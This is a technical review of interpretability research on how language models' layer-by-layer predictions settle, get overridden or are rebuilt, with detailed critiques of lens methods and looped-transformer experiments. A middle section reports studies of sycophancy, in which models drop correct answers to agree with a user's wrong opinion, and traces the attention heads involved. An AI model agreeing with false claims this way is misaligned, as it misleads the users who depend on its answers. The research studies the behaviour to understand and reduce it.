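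The ratio may partly reflect the kind of text in a response. In the example Chen and colleagues plot, function words and stock phrases settle early, while answers and the tokens after operators such as "+" settle late. A wordy response would then have a lower ratio than a terse calculation, even if each kind of token took the same number of layers to settle in both. This would also fit their finding that GPT-OSS-120B writes more and is more accurate at a higher reasoning level, but has a lower ratio. They suggest that computation shifts from the depth of the network to the length of the response, and they warn against comparing the ratio across models or modes. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026), which sets a separate threshold for each architecture, reports that the deep-thinking criterion selects too many tokens to be informative by itself.

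### Late settling in six open models

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) applied the logit lens to six open models with between 7 and 21 billion parameters. It used the strict definition of settling depth, under which the top readout may not change again after a token settles. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in five of the six models. If settling were spread evenly over the layers, the share would be 25%.

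The models continued only nine prompts, always choosing the most likely token, which can make a model repeat itself. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model not trained further after pretraining, used 45 different tokens in a run of 2,048. Repeated text is easy to predict, so this may have lowered its figure. Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-20B also repeated itself a lot, and its predictions settled later than any other model's.

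In gpt-oss-20B, the median token settled at 87% of the depth, so at least half of the tokens would pass an 85% cutoff. In two responses that Chen and colleagues print from the larger GPT-OSS-120B, only 14% and 19% of tokens count as deep-thinking. The models and prompts differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the definitions, because a brief late switch delays settling under Hu's rule but not under Chen's.

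### Yes or no, layer by layer

Fedzechkina and colleagues asked vision-language models whether a picture contained a given object, and used the tuned lens to see whether "yes" or "no" scored higher at each layer. They then counted how often the higher-scoring answer switched from one layer to the next. It switched more often when they added more noise to the picture and when the object was less prominent. They suggest that both conditions "prolong internal deliberation".

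A simpler explanation is that the evidence in these cases is weaker, so the two words have closer scores. If each layer shifts the difference by about 1 point in either direction, a 4-point lead for "yes" will rarely reverse, but a half-point lead often will. Counting switches cannot distinguish a model that reaches one answer and then revises it from one whose scores fluctuate around a near tie. Measuring the size of the lead at each switch would help tell them apart.

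### How lenses and thresholds change the result

The logit lens tends to make predictions look late, because it misses words that are not yet in output format. In some of the cases where Hu reports late settling, the model may therefore have already had the answer and only converted it to output format later. The tuned lens makes predictions look early, because it tends to show predictions the model only reaches in later layers. In GPT-2 Small, Balogh found that after six of the 12 layers, the correct next token ranks first for 8.6% of tokens under the logit lens and 16.2% under the tuned lens. After 11 layers, the figures are 34.4% and 37.3%.

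In the early layers, the choice of lens can reverse a finding. When Gupta and colleagues switched to the logit lens, tokens from the rarest bucket dominated the early readouts instead of the ten most common tokens. They attribute this to the logit lens failing in early layers. The rarest bucket contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a meaningless readout will usually be a token from that bucket.

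The deep-thinking ratio's relationship with accuracy also depends on the measure of distance. For GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME, with a threshold of 0.5, the correlation is 0.87 using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.70 using the KL divergence. When Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.25 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the relationship became noticeably flatter.

*Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) applied three criteria to the same multi-turn agent runs. The cosine criterion marks the depth after which layers' writes mostly reinforce the stream's current direction instead of opposing it. The KL criterion marks where the KL divergence between the logit lens's distribution and the final distribution falls below half its maximum. The overlap criterion marks where the lens's top five tokens overlap the final top five by more than 30%. The table gives the results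 for research tasks as fractions of each model's depth.

| Model | Cosine | KL | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

MiniMax-M2 settles first of the three models by the cosine criterion and last by the overlap criterion. The cosine criterion does not involve a prediction, so it can be met at an early depth while the top-ranked word is still changing. Whether Qwen3 or MiniMax-M2 settles first differs even between the two criteria based on the logit lens.

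## Why a readable answer gets replaced

When the top word in a readout changes between one layer and a later one, at least four different things may have happened.

- The model corrected an early guess, such as a default "the" that gives way to "Paris".
- An intermediate result gave way to the next step, as when 21 gives way to 42 and then 49 in Claude's arithmetic.
- A wrong answer overrode a correct one.
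- Content that the model was holding for some other purpose dropped out of view when the last layers turned to the next token.

A lens shows one word replacing another in all four cases, but interventions should distinguish them. Removing 21 should disrupt the final answer, whereas removing the early "the" should not weaken "Paris". In an override, blocking the later write should restore the correct answer. Removing content held for another purpose should leave the next token unchanged.

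### Thinking of oranges while copying a sentence

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains a clear example of held content. Gurnee and colleagues varied the experiment in which Claude did arithmetic while copying a sentence, telling it to concentrate on citrus fruits instead. At the same token, "ook" in "crookedly", the Jacobian lens returns words such as "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking" at some intermediate layers, and "orange" ranks first over a range of layers. In the final layers, the top readout is again "edly", the rest of the word Claude is copying.

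As in the arithmetic version, a count of switches would treat this change as a revision, although "orange" was probably never a candidate for the next token. Part of the change also comes from the lens, so it does not show that the model stopped representing oranges. At a middle layer, the Jacobian lens measures a vector's effects on later tokens as well as the next one. After the last layer, attention can no longer move content to later positions, so the lens measures only the effect on the next token. "Orange" might still be in the vector, along a direction that no longer affects any output. Even if the last layers do erase it, it can still affect later tokens, because attention at a middle layer reads the middle-layer states of earlier tokens, which the last layers do not alter.

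### Eight examples with the same label

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reports an override in detail. Each prompt contains eight worked examples that pair a short description with a label (for instance, "barks, fetches sticks: dog"), followed by a new description to label. In the misleading version, all eight examples are labelled "cat" and the new description fits a dog. The control version has a balanced mix of labels. The model scores a point if it gives "dog" a higher probability than "cat". Six models with up to 8 billion parameters scored between 0% and 12% on the misleading prompts and between 51% and 86% on the control prompts.

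Liu then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. At layers 9 to 11, "dog" scores higher than "cat" in nearly 100% of cases under both versions. By layer 14, the figure is 0% for the misleading prompts. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct label and then overwrites it.

Accuracy on the control prompts also falls, from about 100% to 49%, which complicates this conclusion because about half of the fall happens without misleading labels. The scoring is a bigger problem because every test item in these results describes a dog. A lens that favoured "dog" over "cat" at layers 9 to 11 regardless of the description would also score 100% in both versions. Liu replies that both versions use the same lens and the same target word, so any bias cancels out of the comparison. But at these layers there is almost no difference between the versions, and the claim that the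 model has the answer rests on the 100% itself. The lens's accuracy on descriptions of cats at the same layers would show whether that 100% reflects recognition or a default to "dog".

Activation patching does not use the lens. In Pythia-1B, Liu took the attention outputs at layers 7, 10 and 11 from a control run with the same test item and inserted them into the misleading run. The probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the control's 44.3%. Liu counts this as recovering 98.4% of the gap. Sets of three layers recovered only 18% on average. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching five layers recovered 89%.

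So attention at these layers carries the labels' effect. The patches do not show that "dog" was ready beforehand, because the inserted outputs come from a run that favours "dog" more and may already contain the answer. In Llama, three of the five layers (7, 9 and 10) also come before the readout collapses. This does not fit a purely late override very well.

It is also debatable whether "dog" is the correct answer. After eight examples labelled "cat", another "cat" is a reasonable prediction of how the text continues. When Liu drew the labels from five nonsense words instead, four models gave those words a combined 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. The late layers may be restricting the output to labels used in the examples, in which case the model could still represent the animal as a dog. Placing one correct example just before the test item raised accuracy from 0% to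 100%, while placing the same example first made no difference.

### Overthinking

Earlier work also found that later layers can make an answer worse. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models correct or incorrect examples and decoded predictions from intermediate layers. Early layers behaved similarly in both cases, but after a "critical layer" the two diverged, and accuracy with incorrect examples fell progressively. Halawi et al. called this overthinking and traced part of it to "false induction heads", late attention heads that attend to the false labels in the examples and copy them. Removing these heads reduced the effect.

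Liu's results show the same late loss of accuracy in another set of models, with the reservations above. They also suggest that copying one false label isn't the whole mechanism, because a head has no single word to copy when the nonsense labels vary.

### When the user states a wrong answer

Models often abandon a correct answer when the user states a wrong one, a form of sycophancy. The evidence that overrides occur in these cases is mixed.

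Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions together with a wrong opinion from the user, and the models agreed with it 64% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens shows little preference for either answer in the first ten layers. Around layers 16 to 19, the preference shifts towards the correct answer if the prompt contains no opinion and towards the user's answer if it does. Wang and colleagues write that the model never develops a strong preference for the correct answer when an opinion is present. This suggests that the opinion prevents the correct answer from forming, rather than overriding it as the paper's title implies.

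Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) support this with patching in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They selected science questions that a model answered correctly from a plain prompt but wrongly when the prompt included an opinion. They replaced the last token's state in the opinion run with the state from the plain run, one layer at a time. For comparison, they also patched into a run without an opinion, in which the correct answer's text appeared under a different letter.

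In the comparison, the patch had almost no effect until layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, so the model does not settle on a letter before about that layer. In the opinion run, the patch began to restore the correct answer around layer 12. The last token's state therefore contains the user's opinion several layers before it contains an answer, and the opinion biases the choice that follows. A small set of early attention heads carries the opinion. Removing them greatly reduced sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. The other two models, also with 7 to 9 billion parameters, showed similar behavior but involved more heads.

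The mechanism is different when the user only asks "Are you sure?". Only four of the ten early heads with the largest effects are the same as when the user names an answer. Several of the others encode the original correct answer but push the model towards a different one. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the correct answer. This is closer to an override, but the model has already written that answer in its previous reply, so the heads may be acting on that word rather than on an answer the model has worked out again.

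Pandey (2026) takes the opposing view in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, many of the heads that respond most strongly to false statements also respond most strongly to a user's false claims. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70%. The heads evidently make the model less likely to agree with a user's false claims.

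However, a model could detect that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is wrong without retrieving the correct answer, "Canberra". Pandey's models had to agree or disagree with a claim, whereas Chen and colleagues' models had to choose an answer, so each account may be right about its own task.

Pandey also used the logit lens to compare trials in which the model gave in with trials in which it resisted. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two groups peaked at layer 19 of 26, 127% above its final size. In Mistral-7B it peaked at 89% above its final size, and in Llama-3.1-70B it did not peak before the final layer. Pandey reads an earlier peak as a sign that the model detects the error and then overrides it. But the gap does not show that the correct answer ever led in the trials where the model gave in. The lack of an earlier peak in the largest model is another reason not to expect this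 pattern everywhere.

A probe could test the two accounts more directly. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) trains a probe on ordinary runs to recover the correct option out of four, then applies it unchanged to runs with social pressure. If pressure only weakens the information, the probe's accuracy should fall towards 25%, which is chance. If accuracy falls below 25%, the states now indicate a wrong option. The same test could be run at every layer. If the correct answer forms and is then overridden, accuracy would be high at first and later fall below 25%. If the opinion prevents the correct answer from forming, accuracy would never be high.

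### When stored facts conflict with the text

Overrides might also occur when a model's stored knowledge conflicts with its prompt. *CoRect* (2026) applied the logit lens to a model's wrong answers and found 154 cases in which the correct answer appeared in intermediate layers but was later replaced. In one example, 111 was strongly favoured before the model answered 5. The paper attributes this to stored knowledge suppressing the answer from the context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that MLPs overwrite the context with memorised facts.

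In a model with dozens of layers, any plausible answer has many chances to appear. The 154 cases show that a correct answer can appear and then be replaced, but not that the model had settled on it. To show that it had, we would also need to know how often an equally plausible wrong answer appears and is then replaced.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) compared a GPT2-XL model that had memorised conflicting facts with one that had not. The entropy of their logit-lens distributions, which is lower when the probability is concentrated on fewer words, fell similarly in both models until layer 40 of 48, then diverged. The paper suggests that the model settles on an answer in early layers and is affected by the conflict only in late ones. But entropy does not show which word is most probable, so two models can become equally confident in different answers.

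### Outvoting a word

A layer can replace a readable word as the top prediction by erasing it or by raising another word's score above it. In the three-coordinate example with Paris and Rome, writing −3 in the Paris direction erases the Paris content, while writing 4 in the Rome direction leaves that content in place but gives Rome a higher score.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) gives a likely example of outvoting. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one-word answers and told it not to use the obvious word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The forbidden word appears in the logit lens only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. When the model avoids the word, the word's probability rises until about layer 25 and then falls. Among prompts that strongly suggest the word, its final probability averages 22% when the model avoids it and 86% when the model uses it. Without the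 instruction, the average is above 90% for both groups.

Rana also measured how much each component adds to the forbidden word's score. In the last layer, the MLP adds 12.4 points when the model disobeys and 9.7 when it obeys, while attention subtracts 0.8 and 1.2 respectively. The last layer therefore raises the word's score overall even when the model obeys, and the word seems to lose because other words' scores rise more.

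To check that the late layers matter, Rana replaced their states with those from a run without the instruction. This raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 38 percentage points in cases where the model had obeyed. The same replacement in early layers had no effect.

On a plot of the readout, this looks just like an override, because a factually correct word ranks first until another word replaces it near the end. But the user asked for this replacement, so the lens readout doesn't show whether a late change is a mistake.

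### Erasure and suppression

Two lines of work from 2023 described attention heads that counteract what is already in the residual stream. One found that six later heads in GELU-4L erase most of what an earlier head wrote. The other, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), studied heads in GPT-2 Small that lower a word's score if earlier layers already favour it and it occurs earlier in the text. If a passage mentions Paris and the early layers predict "Paris" again, such a head attends to the earlier mention and lowers the word's score. This can prevent needless repetition, but it will also lower the score of a correct answer that repeats an earlier word.

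McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and, with weaker effects, in Pythia. These heads also help explain why removing a component often does less damage than expected. If a researcher removes a head that promotes "Paris", the suppressing head has less to respond to, so it subtracts less.

Some MLP neurons have a related effect. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector to the stream, and multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix shows which words' scores it raises or lowers. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a small set of words and have little effect on the rest, while suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a small set. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) examined five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting points. In all five, prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the layers,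 and suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end.

This result has replicated well. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee et al., 2024) found the same order in 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with prediction neurons peaking roughly 85% of the way through the model. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) found both kinds of neuron in the last layers of OLMo-7B, whose MLPs have a different design. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports similar patterns in newer ordinary models and in looped ones.

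The replicated finding is the location of these neurons. Researchers classify them by their weights. These show which words' scores a neuron can lower, but not whether it lowers the score of a correct answer in a particular prompt.

Lad and colleagues propose that the last layers perform "residual sharpening", removing leftover features and concentrating the probability on fewer words. To test this, they ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the model made the final distribution more concentrated, and repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark results. Sharpening would lower the probability of poor candidates, but also of good ones that aren't ranked first, which would help explain why "orange" disappears near the end of the model.

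Balogh measured how much the last MLP in GPT-2 Small helps and harms the model's predictions. Ten of its neurons mainly suppress wrong candidates, and another five push towards common words such as "the" and "in". Removing the ten raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1.3%, while removing the five raised it by only 0.2%. On the 77,950 tokens that looked most routine by Balogh's criterion, the MLP moved the correct word out of first place 3,530 times, or on about 4.5% of them, but moved it into first place more than twice as often, 7,674 times. GPT-2 Small is very small by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

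### Separating scratch space from the answer

Ledger Residuals, the design in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, keeps intermediate work and the answer in separate streams. The scratch stream $D$ starts as the token's embedding, and the commitment stream $C$ starts at zero. Each attention or MLP step $f_\ell$ first reads a normalised mixture of the two:

$$u_\ell = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(D_{\ell-1} + \lambda_\ell \odot C_{\ell-1}), \qquad y_\ell = f_\ell(u_\ell).$$

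The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and the learned weight $\lambda_\ell$ is small, so the step mostly sees the scratch stream. It then updates that stream:

$$D_\ell = D_{\ell-1} - \beta^e_\ell \odot (k_\ell^\top D_{\ell-1})\,k_\ell + \beta^w_\ell \odot g(y_\ell).$$

The middle term erases content along a learned direction $k_\ell$, and the last term writes new content through a learned map $g$. The gates $\beta^e_\ell$ and $\beta^w_\ell$ control how much the step erases and writes. Finally, the step may add to the commitment stream:

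$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell).$$

Here $P$ is another learned map, and the gate $c_\ell$ lies between 0 and 1. It starts out nearly closed in early layers and more open in later ones.

Suppose the scratch stream is (3, 0, 4), with 3 in the Paris direction, and a step adds half of it to an empty commitment stream, which becomes (1.5, 0, 2). If the next step erases along the Paris direction at full strength, the scratch stream becomes (0, 0, 4), but the commitment stream still has 1.5 in that direction. The erasure is exact because it uses the actual stream and not a normalised copy.

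But the design does not guarantee that Paris remains the answer, because later steps can add more to the Rome direction or add a negative amount to the Paris direction. "Append-only" means that the commitment stream has no erase term, and an ordinary residual stream doesn't have one either.

The paper also describes some related designs, none of which reserves a stream for the answer. Hyper-Connections uses several parallel streams but does not give them separate roles. Deep Delta Learning lets layers rewrite content selectively within a single stream. The Dual-Stream Transformer gives attention and the MLPs separate streams and produces its output from both.

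The Ledger Residuals experiment examined massive activations, which are a few coordinates with extremely large values, often at the first token. One theory is that they develop because a single stream has to serve as both scratch space and answer. If so, a separate answer stream should make them unnecessary. In models with 160 million and 290 million parameters, they reappeared in the commitment stream. In the larger model, the largest coordinate in that stream was 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in a standard transformer, but it was more concentrated on the first token.

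This result does not show that answers become stable, because none of the measurements tracks an answer from layer to layer. They cover the size and location of the large values, the prediction error, and the effect of storing the weights at lower precision. A more relevant test would compare flip rates in the commitment stream with those in a standard model of equal accuracy.

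## Whether content is carried forward or rebuilt

Content that no later layer overrides may stay readable to the end of the model. Suppose a lens returns "Italy" at layer 20 and again at layer 40. The vector from layer 20 may have been carried forward and still be in the stream at layer 40. Or the layers in between may have lost "Italy", and a later layer rebuilt it from the prompt or from something related.

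Lens readouts look the same whether the model carries content forward or rebuilds it, so telling the two apart takes an intervention. If a researcher replaces "Italy" with "Spain" at layer 20 and the model carries the content forward, a lens should return "Spain" at layer 40. If the model rebuilds the content, the lens should return "Italy" again. In that case, removing whatever the model rebuilds it from should make "Italy" disappear, even without an edit to the vector for "Italy".

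These tests are hard to interpret in an ordinary transformer because each layer has its own weights, and any layer could be rebuilding the content.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token, so researchers can compare the states at the same point of the block in successive loops. They also know exactly what input each loop receives, and in some models they can change that input.

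Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, compared two looped models with an ordinary one.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro-2.6B, which runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. Each loop after the first receives only the output of the previous one. During training, the unembedding matrix predicts the next token after every loop, and each prediction counts towards the loss. The state at the end of each loop therefore has to be in output format.

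Huginn-0125, from Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, loops a much smaller block. Two opening layers turn the prompt into an encoding $e$. A core of four layers then runs repeatedly, starting from random noise $s_0$ and receiving $e$ again in every loop:

$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}).$$

Two closing layers prepare the output. Geiping and colleagues compare the looping process to gradient descent, which needs the data at every step. They varied the number of loops randomly during training, with a mean of 32, and scored only the final output. Wang and Reid ran the core 16 times, for a total of 68 layer applications, close to the 64 layers of their ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B.

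### Italy on both sides of a loop boundary

Wang and Reid used the Jacobian lens, which measures a state's average effect on the final states. In Ouro's first three loops, this lens returned only punctuation, so they fitted a separate lens for each loop to measure effects on the states at the end of that loop.

One prompt is "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the middle layers of loop 1, the lens returns "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". "Italy", which the prompt never mentions, appears in the middle of loop 2 and is readable again in loops 3 and 4. From the readouts alone, we would conclude that the model computed "Italy" in loop 2 and carried it forward.

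To test this, they took the average Jacobian from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3 and applied it to the loop-2 state. If the model carries "Italy" across in a fixed format, the result should still contain it. They ran the same test within a single Ouro loop and within Qwen.

| Map | Layers spanned | Cosine with the actual later state | Carries "Italy"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to a later layer | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
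| Ouro, middle of a loop to its end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of loop 2 to middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

When the state was mapped across the boundary, the "Italy" component was about a tenth as large as in the real loop-3 state, and no larger than the components for unrelated words. The Qwen map spans a similar number of layers and reproduces the whole state less well, so distance doesn't explain this result.

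Wang and Reid attribute the failure to the change of format at the end of each loop. The logit lens's top word matches the model's final prediction for 92% of tokens at the end of loop 3, but for only 71% one layer before the end of loop 4, much deeper in the model. Each loop seems to convert its results into output format, and the next loop seems to convert them back. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* found independent signs of this in the smaller Ouro 1.4B, where the logit lens's accuracy drops in the early layers of each loop after the first, then recovers.

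The middle layers of different loops nevertheless seem to share a format. The average maps from these layers to the end of their own loop have a cosine similarity of about 0.93 across loops. "Italy" therefore probably has nearly the same direction in the middle of loop 2 and the middle of loop 3, even though the stream does not keep it along that direction in between. Finding a word along the same direction at two depths does not by itself show that the model carried it from one to the other.

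### What the failed map leaves open

Wang and Reid's result is weaker than their description of the content as "destroyed" at the boundary, because their map is an average over prompts, and Ostrow and colleagues showed that averaging suppresses effects that vary with context. Suppose a loop passes on "Italy" by writing it along one direction in half of all prompts and along the opposite direction in the rest. Each prompt's own map would transmit the content in full, but the average map would be zero.

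The experiment therefore rules out a fixed linear translation that works for every prompt, but not one that is non-linear or depends on the prompt. The paper's explanation also implies that the conclusion survives the boundary in output format, which is closer to translation than to destruction. The table covers only one concept in one riddle.

### Editing one loop at a time

Interventions depend less on the average map. Wang and Reid repeated Gurnee and colleagues' swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers. In Qwen, swaps across the middle layers changed the answer to match in 42% of 192 trials. In Ouro, swaps in the middle layers of loops 2, 3 and 4 together worked in 38% of trials, but swaps in a single loop worked in only 21% for loop 2, 29% for loop 3 and 25% for loop 4.

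When loop-2 swaps failed, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop but fell to 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. We would expect this if the later loops rebuild the original answer. Loop-4 swaps instead failed because the original answer already ranked first when the loop began, and the swap lifted the new one only to a median rank of 11.

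Wang and Reid conclude that an edit to Ouro has to cover every remaining loop, but their breakdown by category (48 trials each) shows an exception.

| Loops edited | Countries | Months | Animals | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

For countries, editing loop 2 alone worked almost as well as editing all three loops. Loops 3 and 4 rarely restored the original country. Either they kept the new country, or loop 2 had already produced the new answer and they kept that. Ouro appears to rebuild months and animals much more readily than countries.

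Even when Ouro rebuilds an answer, it does so from other content that it has carried forward, though it is unclear what that content is. Wang and Reid say that later loops work from "the raw context", but Ouro receives the prompt only in loop 1. Whatever loops 3 and 4 used must therefore have been in the states that loop 2 passed on, outside the direction that the swap had edited.

Deletion experiments gave similar results. Wang and Reid first deleted the direction for the concept each question asks about, in loop 2 only, and Ouro still correctly answered all 42 questions it had got right before. When they deleted the ten J-lens directions that best reconstructed each loop-2 state, it answered only 6 of the 42 correctly. With ten random word directions deleted throughout loops 2 to 4, it answered 37 correctly. The later loops could apparently replace one missing concept using related content,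 but not after most of that content was gone too.

### Euro gives way to Italy

If each loop recomputes its content, the content can also change from loop to loop. Wang and Reid tracked this in a harder version of the riddle, where the task is to name the boot-shaped country's currency before 2002. Ouro gives the right answer, the lira.

At every layer and token position, they computed the state's J-space component from up to 25 J-lens vectors. A word scored one point wherever its coefficient exceeded 5% of the state's length. "Euro", a tempting association with currency and 2002, peaked at 259 points in loop 2, then fell to 188. "Italy" rose with every loop, from 177 to 390. The shift from "euro" towards "Italy" appeared under all twelve method settings they tried.

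Huginn got this riddle wrong and answered with the euro. "Italy" and related terms scored only 5 points across all its layers, so the model had hardly any correct content to lose.

The counts pool all token positions, including those in the reply, so they don't show the order of events at any one token. Wang and Reid also didn't remove "euro" to test whether it was competing for the answer. The counts do show that Ouro didn't simply find "Italy" in one loop and store it unchanged. Easier content can be much more stable. For example, when the prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" ranks first at the end of all four loops.

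Zhu and colleagues found larger changes when they asked Ouro 1.4B whether pairs of questions had the same meaning. Only 36.1% of its answers after loop 2 matched those after loop 4. They take this as evidence that the model updates its decision as it loops. However, two fair coin flips would agree half the time, so 36.1% suggests that the two loops lean towards opposite answers. Much of the change could be a shift in the model's default answer, with little reconsideration of individual pairs.

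### A lens with a short range

Huginn has no output-format checkpoint between loops, and at first its content looks much more persistent. Wang and Reid examined the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is" with four lenses, which measure effects on the states after loops 4, 8 and 12 and on the final state. "Tokyo" ranks first in loops 2–3 with the loop-4 lens, loop 7 with the loop-8 lens, loops 10–11 with the loop-12 lens and loops 14–15 with the final-state lens.

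Each lens works only in the one or two loops before its own target. A researcher with a single lens would find "Tokyo" in one short stretch of the model and might conclude that it was absent elsewhere. With all four lenses, it is readable from loop 2 or 3 onwards.

The short range can also create false trends. With only four lenses, later layers happened to be closer to a lens's target than earlier ones, so the number of readable words rose steadily with depth and Huginn appeared to be accumulating content. The rise disappeared when Wang and Reid fitted a lens for every loop. On the prompt they examined most closely, eleven consecutive one-loop windows in the middle of the model each scored between 31 and 44 points.

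An answer can be readable in every loop even if the loops do not work through intermediate steps. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded Huginn's states on arithmetic problems and found little evidence of such steps, but did not rule them out.

### Cutting off and swapping the prompt

Wang and Reid's most informative experiments suggest that Huginn rebuilds content, although their abstract states that it "carries content forward across all sixteen recurrences". Huginn receives the prompt's encoding $e$ again in every loop, so they could change $e$ without editing the state. If the state works as a memory, an answer already in it should remain after $e$ changes.

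They first weakened $e$ from a given loop onwards. At 75% strength, the model still gave its usual next token on at least seven of eight prompts. At 25% or less, it gave that token on none of them, even when $e$ was weakened in only the last four loops. When they removed $e$ completely from loop 8 onwards, the answer's median rank fell from 11 in loop 7 to 2,749 in loop 8 and about 40,000 in later loops, which is no better than chance.

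This alone would not rule out a memory. Huginn's core never ran without $e$ in training, so removing $e$ may break the computation, including any mechanism for keeping an answer.

Swapping $e$ avoids most of this problem, because the core still receives a normal encoding. Wang and Reid replaced $e$ partway through with the encoding of a prompt that differed in one word. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even with swaps as late as loop 12. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one came close to first place within about four.

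A simple model shows how an answer can look permanent under these conditions. Let $x_i$ be the amount of "Tokyo" in the state after loop $i$, and suppose that each loop keeps half of it and takes the other half from the prompt:

$$x_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_{i-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the prompt implies Tokyo and 0 if it doesn't. Once $x$ has reached 1, it stays there for as long as the prompt implies Tokyo, and a lens would return the same word in every loop. But after two loops, three quarters of that content is new. If a swap sets $p$ to 0, $x$ falls to 0.5 and then 0.25. In a system like this, "carried" and "rebuilt" are matters of degree.

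For Huginn, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* estimates the factor corresponding to the one half at 0.24, which would leave about 6% of the old content after two loops. The estimate is rough because it covers only the linear part of the update and leaves out Huginn's rescaling of its state. Still, it fits the two-loop memory found in the swaps. Geiping and colleagues' observation that Huginn follows similar trajectories from different random starting states also fits.

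Huginn also recovers from damage that Ouro does not. Wang and Reid deleted the ten best-fitting directions in the second-to-last of Huginn's lens windows, and 27 of 28 correct answers survived. None survived the same deletion in the last window. After the earlier deletion, Huginn still had several loops to rebuild the content from $e$. Ouro had two full loops left after the equivalent deletion in loop 2, but it received no fresh copy of the prompt.

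The swaps show that a new prompt overrides an old state. They do not show whether an answer could last if nothing contradicted it and the model had learned to keep it. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse in Looped Transformers* (2026) comes closer to testing this by freezing states in small looped models.

### Tokens that settle at different loops

In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) measured how quickly the predictions of a small model of Huginn's type stop changing. The model has 57 million parameters and ran for an average of eight loops in training. After each loop, Logan compared the prediction for every token with the one from the previous loop.

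| Loop | Mean KL divergence from the previous loop | Tokens still changing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 99.8% |
| 6 | 0.0037 | 72.7% |
| 7 | 0.0014 | 33.0% |
| 8 | 0.00054 | 10.0% |
| 16 | 0.0000085 | 0.1% |

A token counts as still changing if its KL divergence is above 0.001. Logan says the median token settles by about loop 6, but by this threshold it settles at loop 7. A separate test stopped each token once its prediction had stabilised. On average, spaces stopped earliest and words latest. This rule used an average of 4.94 loops per token and matched the quality of running every token for eight loops.

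The states also stop changing, with each token's state approaching a fixed point $s^*$ that the core maps to itself: $s^* = R(e, s^*)$. This is compatible with constant rebuilding, because the "Tokyo" model above also has a fixed point. A prediction that no longer changes from loop to loop may still depend on the prompt being fed in at every loop, and Logan did not test this by removing or swapping the input.

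Larger looped models don't all settle. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* reports that over 128 loops, Huginn and two other models quickly approached fixed points, while Ouro 1.4B kept drifting. In the models that settle, each layer of the block has its own fixed point, so the state still changes between layers but repeats from one loop to the next. Even in Huginn, Geiping and colleagues found that the states of some tokens circle or drift in one direction instead of settling.

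### Too many differences between two models

Wang and Reid's comparison can't establish why Ouro and Huginn behave differently, because it includes only one model of each kind and the two differ in several ways. Only Ouro's training scores every loop, and only Huginn receives the prompt again in every loop. Ouro's block has 48 layers and Huginn's has 4, and the models also differ in size, data and normalisation. Wang and Reid acknowledge that any of these differences could matter.

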